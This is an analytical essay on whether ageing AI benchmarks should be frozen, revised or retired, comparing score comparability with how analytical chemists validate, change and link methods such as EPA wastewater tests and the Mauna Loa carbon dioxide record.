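# Freezing or Retiring AI Safety Benchmarks: Comparability over Time and the Example of Validated Chemical Methods

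## What a benchmark score depends on, and what freezing one means

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and regulators use the scores to compare one model with another, and this year's models with last year's. Each benchmark stands in for a construct, a property that nobody can measure directly, such as coding skill or willingness to refuse harmful requests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, gives GSM8K as an example. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the reference answer.

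As models improve, a benchmark's maintainers have to decide whether to leave it alone, change it or withdraw it. Analytical chemists face a similar choice with validated methods, which are test procedures that documented trials have shown to be fit for a stated purpose.

WorkBench, a test of office work, shows why the choice between freezing and retiring a benchmark is awkward. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) attempts 690 tasks in a mock office with a calendar, an inbox and a customer database. A program then checks whether the databases end up in the right state. In March 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that the best agent in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 98%.

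In between, though, Styles and Miller had repaired the test. One task told the agent to push a meeting back by two hours, which broke the prompt's rule that no meeting may end after 6pm, so a model that correctly declined was marked wrong. To see how much such repairs mattered, they reran GPT-4 on both versions. It scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. Because the model was the same, the eight-point difference does not reflect progress in AI.

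The re-run also scored six points higher than the result published in 2024, 49% against 43%, on the same version of the test. Styles and Miller do not explain the difference. The most likely cause is the software around the model or run-to-run variation. The gain to 98% is 55 points from the published 43%, but only 41 from GPT-4's score on the corrected version. Even 41 points may overstate the improvement, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have memorised some of them.

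Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line, is a similar case to WorkBench. After 28 of its 89 tasks were repaired in May 2026, one unchanged pairing of agent and model scored about 12 points higher.

### The parts of a protocol

The protocol is everything besides the model that produces a score. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, defines it as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". Its main parts are these:

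- The items are the questions or tasks, with their reference answers. They settle what subject matter and what range of difficulty the score covers.
- The prompts are the wording that puts each item to the model and tells it what form the answer should take.
- The tools are whatever the model may use besides its own text, such as a web search or a command line.
- The scaffold is the software that connects the model to those tools and gives it memory and repeated attempts. Many authors call it a harness.
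- The computing budget limits how long the model may reason, how often it may try, and how much memory and processor time its programs may take.
- The scoring rule turns an output into a mark, for instance by comparing it with the reference answer or by running a suite of tests on the code.
- The judge is a second AI model that does the marking where no simple program can. About 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used one for at least part of the score.

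A score also depends on less visible choices, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the company whose servers run the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a test of several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Every model's score varied by provider, partly because some providers cut answers short.

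Some parts affect the score more than others. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance because the test is so small. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The score also depends, less obviously, on the computing budget. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of an earlier version of Terminal-Bench under six limits on memory and processor use, with the same model, scaffold and tasks. Scores were 6 points higher under the loosest limit than under the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let agents succeed by methods that tighter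 limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages, so the benchmark was in effect a different test.

The parts of a benchmark setup also interact. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, swapping the scaffold while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered the score by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the time limit largely explained the scaffold's apparent effect.

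The effect of the scoring rule is the easiest to isolate, because the same model behaviour can be scored again under a different rule. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a fault in the way one agent benchmark checked its results. Replaying 4,320 archived runs against a corrected check lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 points depending on the agent, so the correction also changed the gaps between agents.

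### The score as a formula

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts all this into one line, which reads as follows once the labels repeated on the score and the error term are dropped:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is the observed score. It is labelled by the model $m$, the benchmark family $b$ (such as WorkBench), the version $v$, the prompting or agent set-up $p$, the computing budget $r$, the judge or scoring procedure $j$, and the date $t$. $\theta$ is the model's underlying ability on that date, which nobody observes directly and which may be several abilities rather than one. The function $h$ describes how a given version of a benchmark turns ability into a score under a given set-up, and $\varepsilon$ is error, including random variation between runs. Costa uses "protocol" only for $p$, but the sense used above also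 includes the items, the budget and the judge.

The equation is an accounting identity that helps show what a comparison assumes; Costa does not estimate it from data. If two scores have the same $b$, $v$, $p$, $r$ and $j$, then apart from error the difference between them comes from $\theta$, which is what people usually mean by progress. In the GPT-4 re-run, $m$ stayed the same and $v$ changed, so the eight-point difference came from $h$. Between the 43% score in 2024 and the 98% score in 2026, the model, the version and the agent set-up all changed, so we cannot tell from the two scores alone how much each change contributed to the 55-point difference.

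Even with everything matched, equal steps in score need not be equal steps in ability, because $h$ is rarely a straight line and flattens near the top. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In that model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier determines an AI system's position on a general capability scale to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4 points.

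### Four things to do with an ageing test

Imagine a test of 100 coding questions, released in 2024, on which model A scored 60. Two years later the maintainers learn that five of the answer keys are wrong and that solutions to ten other questions have been circulating online. The newest models all score 93 or 94.

Freezing means keeping the whole protocol of that version unchanged after release. New models get the same 100 questions with the same prompts, tools, scaffold, time limit and marking, and the five wrong answer keys stay uncorrected. A new model's 94 can then be compared directly with model A's 60. But a prompt that suited the models of 2024 may not elicit a later model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators always to keep the scoring constant, but to choose how strictly they standardise prompts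 and settings according to the purpose of the test.

A revision is a new version with items or settings corrected, added or removed. The work it requires depends on what changed. If the maintainers only correct the five answer keys, and someone kept model A's answers, they can re-mark those answers and may find that the score should have been 63. If they reword a question, it becomes a different task, and they must run model A on it again. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks that test decisions made under written policies, makes the same distinction. It also recommends that anyone who leaves items out report both totals, which here would be the original 100 questions and the 90 that remain without the leaked ones.

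Maintainers retire, or deprecate, a version by withdrawing it from use on current and future models. Model A's score of 60 stays in the archive, but they add no new scores. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks on new models, has done this with one version of Terminal-Bench. Its page *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) still shows the old results, with the two leaders at 87.64% and 87.27%. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) also treats revision as a milder form of deprecation, which it calls partial deprecation.

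Continuous refreshing means revising a benchmark routinely. Every few months the maintainers of the imaginary test would drop the questions that every new model gets right, repair faulty ones and write replacements, until few of the original 100 were left. Terminal-Bench now works this way. For version 4.0 its maintainers removed eight tasks and fixed 19, and they defined what a change in each digit of the version number means. When the first digit changes, users must run their models again. When the second changes, they must re-mark stored answers, and when the third changes, old results still stand.

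Three kinds of ageing push maintainers towards one or other of these courses.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and its scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both conditions, and uses "stagnation" for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but still score well below the ceiling.

Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items or their answers, in training or during the test. The score then overstates the model's ability.

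Drift is a change over time in what the same score means, even if the test has not changed. San Joaquin and colleagues describe one form, semantic drift, in which a task or label changes meaning because language or social conventions have changed.

### Tests of capability and tests of behaviour

Safety researchers use two kinds of benchmark that look alike on a leaderboard. Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer system, so a high score is a warning. Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, such as how often it refuses to help a user break into one, and a high refusal rate is, on its face, reassuring.

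Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They note that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 by any ordinary measure, yet a safety assessor may judge it worse because, unlike GPT-2, it could help design a weapon. They also caution that a refusal rate is only a proxy, and that a higher rate does not necessarily bring a corresponding drop in real-world harm.

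An inflated score can therefore mislead in opposite directions. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, while one whose developer trained it to refuse the exact prompts in a refusal test looks safer than it is. Refusals can also lower scores on knowledge tests, since a model that declines to answer a question about hacking scores zero on it whatever it knows. That is one reason the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were switched on.

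### Why anyone wants old and new scores side by side

The most obvious reason to freeze a benchmark is to see a trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The growth rate of that length means little unless the measurements are comparable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say in the rest of their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

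Forecasters predict when models will reach a given level of ability by extending a line through past scores. Where one version of a test replaced another, they need a rule for converting scores between the two. Costa tried to build such rules from six or seven models tested on both versions, which were too few to establish anything but large differences.

Risk thresholds are the most demanding use of a benchmark score, because a limit set one year still works the next only if the score still means the same thing. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" on certain measurements, and that each company commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's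 record of one candidate measurement, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before any further training.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with an ageing benchmark. Some would freeze it because they value an unbroken record more than an up-to-date test. Others would retire it as soon as models have saturated or learned it, because they think a familiar score that has become meaningless is worse than no score. A third group would revise it and link the versions. They would measure some items or models, called anchors, under both versions and use the results to estimate how to convert old scores into new ones.

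Which of them is right turns on four questions:

1. Does a fixed test keep its meaning once models have learned it?
2. Can anyone really hold a whole protocol fixed?
3. How accurately can a link carry scores from one version to the next?
4. Do safety decisions need a long record, or a test that is current?

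## The case for keeping a test unchanged: validated methods in analytical chemistry

A factory in the United States that discharges wastewater into a river needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant the wastewater may contain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a list of approved test methods, and the factory must use them to show that it has met its limits, as EPA's *Solutions to Analytical Chemistry Problems with Clean Water Act Methods* (2007) explains. The factory therefore cannot switch to another method that finds less pollution.

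A frozen benchmark would bring a similar discipline to AI. The strongest case for it is that a score has no meaning apart from the procedure that produced it. A score of fourteen out of twenty describes performance on those twenty questions, asked in that way and marked by that rule. Anyone who changes the questions or the time limit, however good the reasons, is measuring something else and should start a new record under a new name. On this view, a test whose faults stay the same is better for tracking progress than one that keeps being improved.

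Chemistry supports part of this argument, but how much depends on what chemists hold fixed and what kind of quantity a benchmark score is.

### How chemists validate a method

To validate a method, drug companies in Europe follow the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023). ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules.

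Suppose a company sells a tablet that should contain 100 mg of a drug, and it has a new method for measuring the drug. Its chemists first write down what the method is for, which properties they will test, and what results will count as a pass. They then examine six things:

- Specificity is whether the method responds to the drug and not to something else. The chemists add likely impurities to the sample and check that the result stays the same, or they compare it with the result of a second method that works on a different principle.
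- Range is the span of amounts over which the method performs well enough. For the drug content of a product it usually runs from 80% to 120% of the declared amount, here 80 to 120 mg. The chemists measure at least five concentrations across the range to see whether the response rises in a straight line.
- Accuracy is closeness to the true or accepted value. The chemists can add a known amount of the drug to a mixture of the tablet's other ingredients and see how much of it the method finds. They can also measure a reference material, a stable and uniform substance with well-established properties.
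- Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. The minimum is nine measurements spread over the range, or six at the expected concentration. The chemists also vary the day, the analyst and the equipment, and if the method is to become a standard, several laboratories should try it.
- The detection limit is the smallest amount that the method can pick up. It matters for traces of an impurity more than for the drug itself.
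- Robustness is whether the method still works when someone deliberately alters its settings a little, such as the flow rate. Chemists usually check this while they are developing the method.

One of the accepted ways to estimate the detection limit is a formula:

$$DL = \frac{3.3\,\sigma}{S}$$

The detection limit is $3.3\sigma/S$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the instrument's response, which chemists can find by measuring blank samples that contain none of the substance, and $S$ is the amount the reading rises per unit of concentration. If blank readings have a standard deviation of 2 units and each milligram per litre adds 10 units, the detection limit is 0.66 milligrams per litre. Replacing 3.3 with 10 gives the smallest concentration the method can measure with suitable precision, which is 2 milligrams per litre in this example.

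A validated method comes with a statement of the range in which it works. Some antibody-based tests have an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends, and a chemist would not report a number from the flat parts. Benchmark scores also flatten near the ceiling, so a benchmark on which every new model scores 98% is out of range. A chemist can dilute a sample that is too strong and measure it again, but model testing has no equivalent step. At the other end, if every model scores zero on a test of dangerous capability, the capability may be absent or too small for the test to detect. Anyone who cites chemistry in favour of freezing a benchmark therefore has to accept that the frozen test has a limited range and state that range.

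### What a laboratory must show before it changes a method

The US rule on changes to wastewater methods is a section of the federal regulations numbered 40 CFR 136.6. In the 2011 edition, EPA let a laboratory modify an approved method as long as it kept the same reagents and reactions and the same technique for identifying and measuring the pollutant. The laboratory could buy a similar device from another supplier, for example, or use a different type of column to separate the chemicals. It then had to do four things:

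1. Run the approved method's quality-control tests on the modified method and meet the same pass marks. (If the approved method had no adequate tests of its own, EPA specified others.)
2. Try the modified method on every type of wastewater that it meant to analyse. After nine different types it could use the method on all of them.
3. Analyse representative samples and show that the results were as good as those of the unmodified method, or better.
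4. Write the change up with a reference number, a revision number and a date, and keep the test results for an auditor.

EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (2012) added more examples of allowed and prohibited changes to methods. Laboratories can still make the allowed changes without asking the agency. According to EPA's *Alternate Test Procedures*, a page last updated in December 2025, a developer who switches to a different kind of detector has to try the method on several kinds of sample in independent laboratories, and EPA invites public comment before adding the method to its list of approved methods. EPA's *Application for and approval of alternate test procedures for nationwide use* (2014) also requires data comparing the new method with the reference method.

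Drug regulators likewise ask for more evidence when the change is larger. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023) allows a company to modify a method or replace it outright, and gives these examples of what the company should do:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| New measuring principle | Validate the new method in full. Also compare old and new on representative samples and reference materials, or show that the new method separates acceptable from unacceptable results about as well, or both. |
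| Same principle, altered method | Revalidate the properties that the change affects. Add the same comparisons where appropriate. |
| Same method, new laboratory | Revalidate in part or in full, compare results on the same materials, or justify doing neither. |

Different numbers from the new method can be acceptable if the company has worked out what the difference means for the limits that the product must meet. That would be a sensible standard for an AI benchmark with a risk threshold, where what matters is whether a new version would put the same models above the threshold.

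Drug companies can also agree some changes with the regulator in advance. If a company has shown that a method works anywhere between two temperatures, and the regulator has approved that range, the company may move within it without notifying anyone. *The Role of Enhanced Analytical Procedure Development in Facilitating Post-Approval Changes* (2025) describes the older route, a separate application after approval, as comparatively slow and burdensome. Some methods need regular rebuilding. Under Q14, companies that use a statistical model to turn a whole spectrum into one number should keep checking the model against known samples. If the model goes wrong, they may have to add new calibration samples and drop irrelevant ones, then validate the updated model against the same criteria as before.

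EPA periodically revises its list of approved methods. Its reasons for one round of changes included better data and advances in technology (EPA, 2024). EPA's *Methods Update Rules* describes another proposal, signed in December 2024, to add three new methods.

Chemists do change validated methods, but they insist that whoever changes a method tests the change first and does not present the altered method as the original. The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's *Identifying and Performing Modifications to Methods on Scopes of Accreditation* (2025), a US Defense Department memo on laboratory accreditation, allows a laboratory to be accredited for a modified method that fails the memo's requirements, but forbids using the original method's number in the modified method's title, even as "537 Mod". A similar rule for AI benchmarks would bar developers who run a benchmark with their own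 scaffold and a longer time limit from reporting the result under the benchmark's usual name.

### When the method is the definition

The 2011 rule was much stricter for one class of pollutants, method-defined analytes. EPA defined a method-defined analyte as one "defined solely by the method used to determine the analyte". Laboratories could not modify the approved method at all when measuring these analytes, which included oil and grease, turbidity and total suspended solids.

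Total suspended solids are, roughly, what a specified filter catches when a laboratory pours water through it. A finer filter catches more. There is no true amount of suspended solids independent of the filter, so the two filters measure different quantities, and the higher figure does not correct the lower one. A permit limit written for one filter has no definite meaning for the other.

The amount of carbon dioxide in a litre of air, by contrast, does not depend on how it is measured. If two instruments disagree, at least one is wrong, and a chemist can find out which by testing both on a gas of known composition. Chemists therefore have much more freedom to change methods here, as the best-known carbon dioxide record shows.

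### Changing instruments at Mauna Loa

Two American institutions measure carbon dioxide independently at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography began in 1958, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began in 1974.

The Scripps record looks at first like a success for freezing. Its original analyser, which used radio tubes and a paper chart recorder, collected data without a change in configuration from March 1958 to January 2006, according to NOAA, which keeps it as a museum piece.

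NOAA has changed its own equipment more often. According to the change log in NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, it replaced an analyser in 2010 after the readings began to jump between two levels about 0.4 parts per million (ppm) apart. In April 2019 it switched from infrared absorption to a technique that measures how quickly laser light fades between mirrors. When an eruption stopped work at the observatory in November 2022, NOAA measured from a neighbouring mountain until the following July.

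The record survived the change of analyser because of a set of gas cylinders. Tans and Thoning (2008), in *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa*, which they have since updated, describe the routine. Once an hour the analyser measures gas from a reference cylinder. About every two weeks it also measures five standard gases, with known carbon dioxide levels from about 350 to 430 ppm, and NOAA fits a curve to the results:

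$$x = c_0 + c_1 d + c_2 d^2$$

In this equation, $x$ is the carbon dioxide level and $d$ is the difference between the analyser's reading for a gas and its reading for the reference cylinder. The five standards determine the three coefficients. A new analyser gets new coefficients, but $x$ still means the same thing, even if the analyser works on a different principle. As a check, NOAA also measures gas from two cylinders of known content every day as if their content were unknown.

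Laboratories establish and check what the standards contain using methods that don't depend on the analyser at Mauna Loa. For a small set of primary cylinders, NOAA measures the pressure, temperature and volume of an air sample, then freezes out the carbon dioxide and measures that too. Other laboratories have checked the resulting scale by weighing pure carbon dioxide into clean air.

The values of the primary cylinders can be wrong, and NOAA has revised them more than once. In 2011 it moved its older data to a scale called X2007. It worked out new values for the reference gases, then recalculated each measurement from the voltages the analyser originally produced. Figures for the 1980s rose by about 0.2 ppm. Ten years later it moved the Mauna Loa record to the current scale, X2019. Hall, Crotwell and colleagues (2021), in *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere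 Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration*, had found that NOAA's software was using a gas property for the wrong temperature, and that a little carbon dioxide was disappearing during the measurement, probably into rubber seals. They corrected 93% of the old laboratory records. The new scale is 0.18 ppm higher at 400 ppm.

NOAA published a linear conversion for laboratories that could not recalculate from raw data. It said the conversion was valid only between 250 and 520 ppm, with an error on NOAA's own air data that averaged 0.03 ppm and reached 0.09 ppm in some years. NOAA also warned against mixing the old and new scales in one record, and supported the old scale until the end of 2022 so that everyone could switch completely.

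Scripps also revised its figures in February 2021, when it adopted a new scale that lowered recent readings from its Mauna Loa analyser by 0.08 ppm (Scripps CO2 Program, *Atmospheric CO2 Data*). As part of the update, Walker and Keeling dropped a 0.12 ppm correction that Scripps had been adding to those readings (*Special considerations for updating the primary in situ Mauna Loa record*, 2021). The new scale applied to data from 1974 onwards, so it changed decades of results from an analyser that Scripps had kept in its original configuration.

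Even so, the two institutions' monthly averages differed by only 0.07 ppm on average between 1974 and 2019, while the carbon dioxide level rose past 400 ppm. Freezing the apparatus contributed little to this agreement, since Scripps kept one analyser for almost 48 years and NOAA did not. The records agree because both institutions could trace their readings to gases of known content. Mauna Loa is therefore a very good example of revising and linking. It supports revising AI benchmarks only if benchmark scores can also be traced to a known reference.

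### Which kind of quantity is a benchmark score?

For the most part, a benchmark score is like a measurement of suspended solids, because the test defines the quantity being measured. To treat coding skill as NOAA treats carbon dioxide, evaluators would need a model whose coding skill they knew from something other than a coding test. They can run an old model on two versions of a benchmark, as Styles and Miller did with GPT-4 on WorkBench. This shows how the versions differ for GPT-4, but not GPT-4's true ability at office work, because evaluators have no equivalent of measuring the pressure and volume of a gas. We may well prefer the score on the corrected version, which no longer marks some good answers wrong, but then we are choosing a better definition of that ability.

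The comparison with a filter is even closer for the scaffold. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of systems that repair software, treats each system as a language model plus a scaffold. In some systems, people set the steps in advance, including where the model looks for the fault and when it writes a repair. In others, the model decides what to do next. Evaluators who move a model from one kind of scaffold to the other change the job it has to do, and so change part of what they measure, whereas NOAA's laser instrument still counted the same molecules.

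A refusal rate depends even more clearly on the test procedure, because the same model would have a different rate on a list with more ambiguous prompts.

A reasonable objection is that people care whether a model can do office work, not about WorkBench scores for their own sake. Being able to do office work seems to be a real property of a model, and a company that uses the model will soon find out whether it has that ability. If models that do well on one coding test also do well on others, the tests presumably have something in common that no single test defines. Some researchers go further and place models on a single scale of general capability.

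I think the objection is right about the construct, since coding skill may exist apart from any test, but wrong about the score. A scale of general capability has to be estimated from test scores, so it cannot check them independently the way a weighed amount of gas can check a chemical method. Until somebody finds an independent check, an evaluator who changes a benchmark cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the difference comes from correcting the measurement and how much from measuring something else.

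METR's task lengths are a partial exception, because they are measured in hours of a skilled person's time, a unit that doesn't depend on any benchmark. In principle, METR can replace old tasks with new ones, time people on them, and keep the same unit. But the result still depends on which tasks METR chooses and which people it times, and an hour of debugging may not be as hard for a model as an hour of writing a report.

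Benchmarks also differ from wastewater tests in a way that matters for freezing. When a regulator limits suspended solids, the filter test defines what it is regulating. People who quote a benchmark score usually want to draw a conclusion about ability or safety in general, and models, unlike wastewater, can learn the test. Freezing a benchmark keeps the definition of its score the same but doesn't ensure that the score still supports that conclusion.

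### What freezing would give AI testing

The most obvious benefit of keeping a test unchanged is that other people can reproduce a result. If Styles and Miller had kept every part of the 2024 protocol when they reran GPT-4 on the original WorkBench, only ordinary variation between runs could have explained the six-point gap. Chemists test for reproducibility by sending identical samples to several laboratories.

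Trends would also be easier to read, because nobody would have to subtract the effect of repaired questions or a longer time limit. Freezing the test would also help with limits on AI development of the kind that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed. Two companies can both apply a limit of 70% on a named and frozen version. If the maintainers can change that version, they can tighten or loosen the limit without anyone voting on it.

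People can still publish a better version of a test after one version is frozen. In 2012 EPA revised its method for oil and grease but kept accepting the older version for existing permits, many of which named that version. The agency could do this partly because the two versions were not very different. Benchmark maintainers could also keep an old version running alongside the new one, though this would mean testing every model twice.

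Not all AI researchers share this view of static tests. Jiang and colleagues describe systems that build new coding tasks automatically, and say these help make up for the "limited timeliness of static benchmarks". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes a position closer to the chemists', advising that scoring be kept constant.

Finally, a fixed method protects against bias from interested parties. AI companies report scores for their own models, and changing the scaffold alone can raise a score by 15 points. A company that could choose the scaffold, the time limit and the test version after seeing the results could pick the most flattering combination without cheating and defend every choice as reasonable. A protocol that somebody else fixed beforehand removes most of that freedom.

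But people may also defend an old test because it serves their interests. In the same 2012 decision, EPA put off approving a new method for PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The approved methods measured PCBs only as seven commercial mixtures, while the new one could measure all 209 individual compounds. Of the 35 organisations and individuals who commented, five supported approval. Industry groups were critical, and commenters cited the method's cost, its possible effects on compliance monitoring, and detailed faults in the validation study. Some of the technical criticism may have been sound, and EPA said its decision did not count against the method's merits. Still, companies that discharge PCBs had an obvious reason to prefer the test that could detect less. An AI company whose models do well on an old safety benchmark would have the same reason to want it frozen.

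## What happened when established chemical tests had to change

Oil and grease is one of the quantities defined only by the test that measures them, and in the 1990s the United States had to change the test. Laboratories shook a water sample with the solvent Freon-113, drew off the solvent, evaporated it and weighed the residue. But Freon-113 damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, phased it out. Any other solvent would dissolve a slightly different mixture, and thousands of discharge permits contained limits based on the Freon test.

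Diabetes specialists had a related problem with HbA1c, a blood test. Doctors had taken their treatment targets from a clinical trial, and chemists then developed a more specific method of measuring HbA1c that gave lower numbers. A single equation could convert between the two scales. EPA never found such an equation for oil and grease, and the reason bears on whether benchmark scores can be converted.

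### Finding a substitute for Freon

EPA could not easily drop the oil and grease test and limit specific chemicals instead. It told laboratories that US law required it to regulate oil and grease, and that removing the requirement would take an act of Congress or a contentious change to its own list of pollutants (EPA, 2000).

EPA therefore looked for a solvent that would behave as much like Freon as possible. According to its *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Oil and Grease* (1999), the agency ran side-by-side tests on about 35 types of wastewater, from 39 facilities in one study and 25 in another. EPA later acknowledged that no substitute gave results statistically comparable to Freon's. It chose n-hexane, a flammable solvent that extracted 96% as much material as Freon overall and had a convenient boiling point.

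EPA argued in 1999 that the 4% shortfall was not statistically significant. A single measurement of oil and grease has an error of about 10%, so the agency put a "coarse" range of 76% to 116% around the average. That range includes 100%, but at its lower end hexane would extract nearly a quarter less than Freon. The range also seems to be just the average plus or minus twice the error of one measurement, which is a poor guide to the uncertainty of an average taken over dozens of sites. More importantly, an average near 100% does not show that the two solvents agree on any particular wastewater, and the agency accepted that hexane could extract more than Freon from some discharges and less from others.

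The results of a laboratory study in late 1997 seemed more reassuring. Laboratories using Freon analysed 1,101 samples and those using hexane analysed 353, and both groups found an average of 11.4 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The hexane results were only slightly more scattered, with a standard deviation of 2.4 mg/L against 2.1 for Freon.

The two findings are compatible because studies of this kind use prepared samples. Real oil and grease is a mixture of fuels, waxes, soaps, cooking fats and other substances, in proportions that vary between factories, and each solvent dissolves some of these better than others. Prepared samples are much simpler. For routine quality checks on the hexane method, for example, laboratories add only two substances to clean water, hexadecane to represent diesel oil and stearic acid to represent animal fat. If both solvents dissolve everything in a prepared sample,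 they will give the same result for it, even if their results for laundry waste differ widely. EPA's studies found no significant difference between the solvents on petroleum-based samples. The 1997 result is therefore good evidence that laboratories could carry out the new method properly, but weak evidence that the old permit limits would still mean the same thing.

Many commenters on the proposal wanted to keep Freon indefinitely, citing the difference in results and the danger of working with hexane, which is flammable and can damage nerves. One argued that the change would make every limit based on Freon obsolete. EPA conceded that "no two extraction solvents" would give exactly the same results. But more than 600 categories of industry had their own rules, nearly all with a limit for oil and grease, and the agency thought working out new limits would take too much time and money.

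### Two approved tests and a comparison at each site

In 1999 EPA approved Method 1664A, the hexane method, without withdrawing Method 413.1, the main Freon method. It expected that laboratories could buy Freon until 2005 under an exemption in the treaty. Within months its lawyers concluded that US law was stricter than the treaty and that production and imports had to stop at the start of 2000. Laboratories could still use up their stocks. EPA's *Oil and Grease Measurements* dates the formal withdrawal of the Freon methods to March 2007.

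The agency advised most dischargers to switch to the hexane method. Those who feared that it would push their results over their permit limit could compare the two methods on their own wastewater, and the permitting authority could then adjust the limit or apply a conversion factor. The comparison took 42 analyses, three by each method on each of seven days spread over at least a month. Laboratories had to use the same extraction technique for both methods, so that only the solvent changed.

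The calculation uses logarithms, so that one very high reading does not dominate. If $M_{1j}$ is the average logarithm of the hexane results on day $j$, and $M_{2j}$ is the same for Freon, the root-mean-square deviation is

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7}\left(M_{1j}-M_{2j}\right)^2}$$

This is the typical size of the gap between the methods. Squaring the differences keeps days when hexane gives a higher result from cancelling days when it gives a lower one. If the scatter among repeat analyses could explain the gap, the two methods count as equivalent at that site and the limit stays as it is. If the gap is too large to be explained by scatter, the laboratory checks whether it is about the same every day, because only a steady gap justifies a conversion factor.

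EPA illustrates this with two hypothetical sets of results. In one, hexane gives a lower reading than Freon every day. The root mean square deviation (RMSD) is 0.503, well above the 0.177 that scatter alone could produce, and the gap is steady enough to convert hexane results to the Freon scale. A new hexane result of 23 mg/L becomes 39 mg/L.

In the other, both methods average about 24 mg/L over the seven days, but hexane reads 9 mg/L lower than Freon on the first day and 7 mg/L higher on the fourth. The guidance does not allow a correction factor here because no single factor can correct differences in opposite directions.

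Even an allowed conversion can be rough. The guidance multiplies the logarithm of the hexane result by 1.17, which raises higher readings by a larger percentage, but the steadiness check tests only whether the ratio between the two methods stays constant. On the day with the highest readings in the first example, hexane averaged 34 mg/L and Freon averaged 47 mg/L, but the formula would convert the hexane average to about 62 mg/L.

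Staying close to the old test also kept EPA from making a more efficient technique the standard. Trapping oil and grease on a disk or cartridge uses much less solvent and involves less handling than shaking the water with solvent. EPA told laboratories that it would have chosen the disk or cartridge had it been "starting from scratch", but it kept the shaking because the existing limits came from tests done that way. Laboratories could use a disk or cartridge if they took responsibility for showing that the results were equivalent.

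Regulations barred laboratories from altering tests of this kind on their own, but Method 1664A itself allowed changes to some less important details. Reding (2009), an EPA official, confirmed in a memo that laboratories could evaporate the solvent in a beaker or an aluminium pan, or collect a smaller sample if they still passed the quality checks. They could not rinse the empty sample bottle with methanol, because a second solvent can change the chemistry. Benchmark maintainers who want to freeze a test would need a similar list of which settings affect the score and which do not.

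### A cleaner test that EPA would not approve nationwide

By 2010, ASTM International, a standards organisation, had published D7575, a method that needed no solvent. A membrane catches the oil and grease, and an instrument measures them with infrared light. Supporters described the method as faster and cheaper than the one using hexane, and it spared laboratory staff from handling hexane.

EPA at first left D7575 off its list of approved methods, then reconsidered and asked for comments. About a third of the 106 responses supported approval. In March 2013 EPA refused to approve the method for nationwide use, though it called it a "good stand alone method". In laboratory tests on 13 types of wastewater, D7575 was at least as precise as the hexane method within its working range of 5 to 200 mg/L, and recovered known amounts of oil and grease at least as well.

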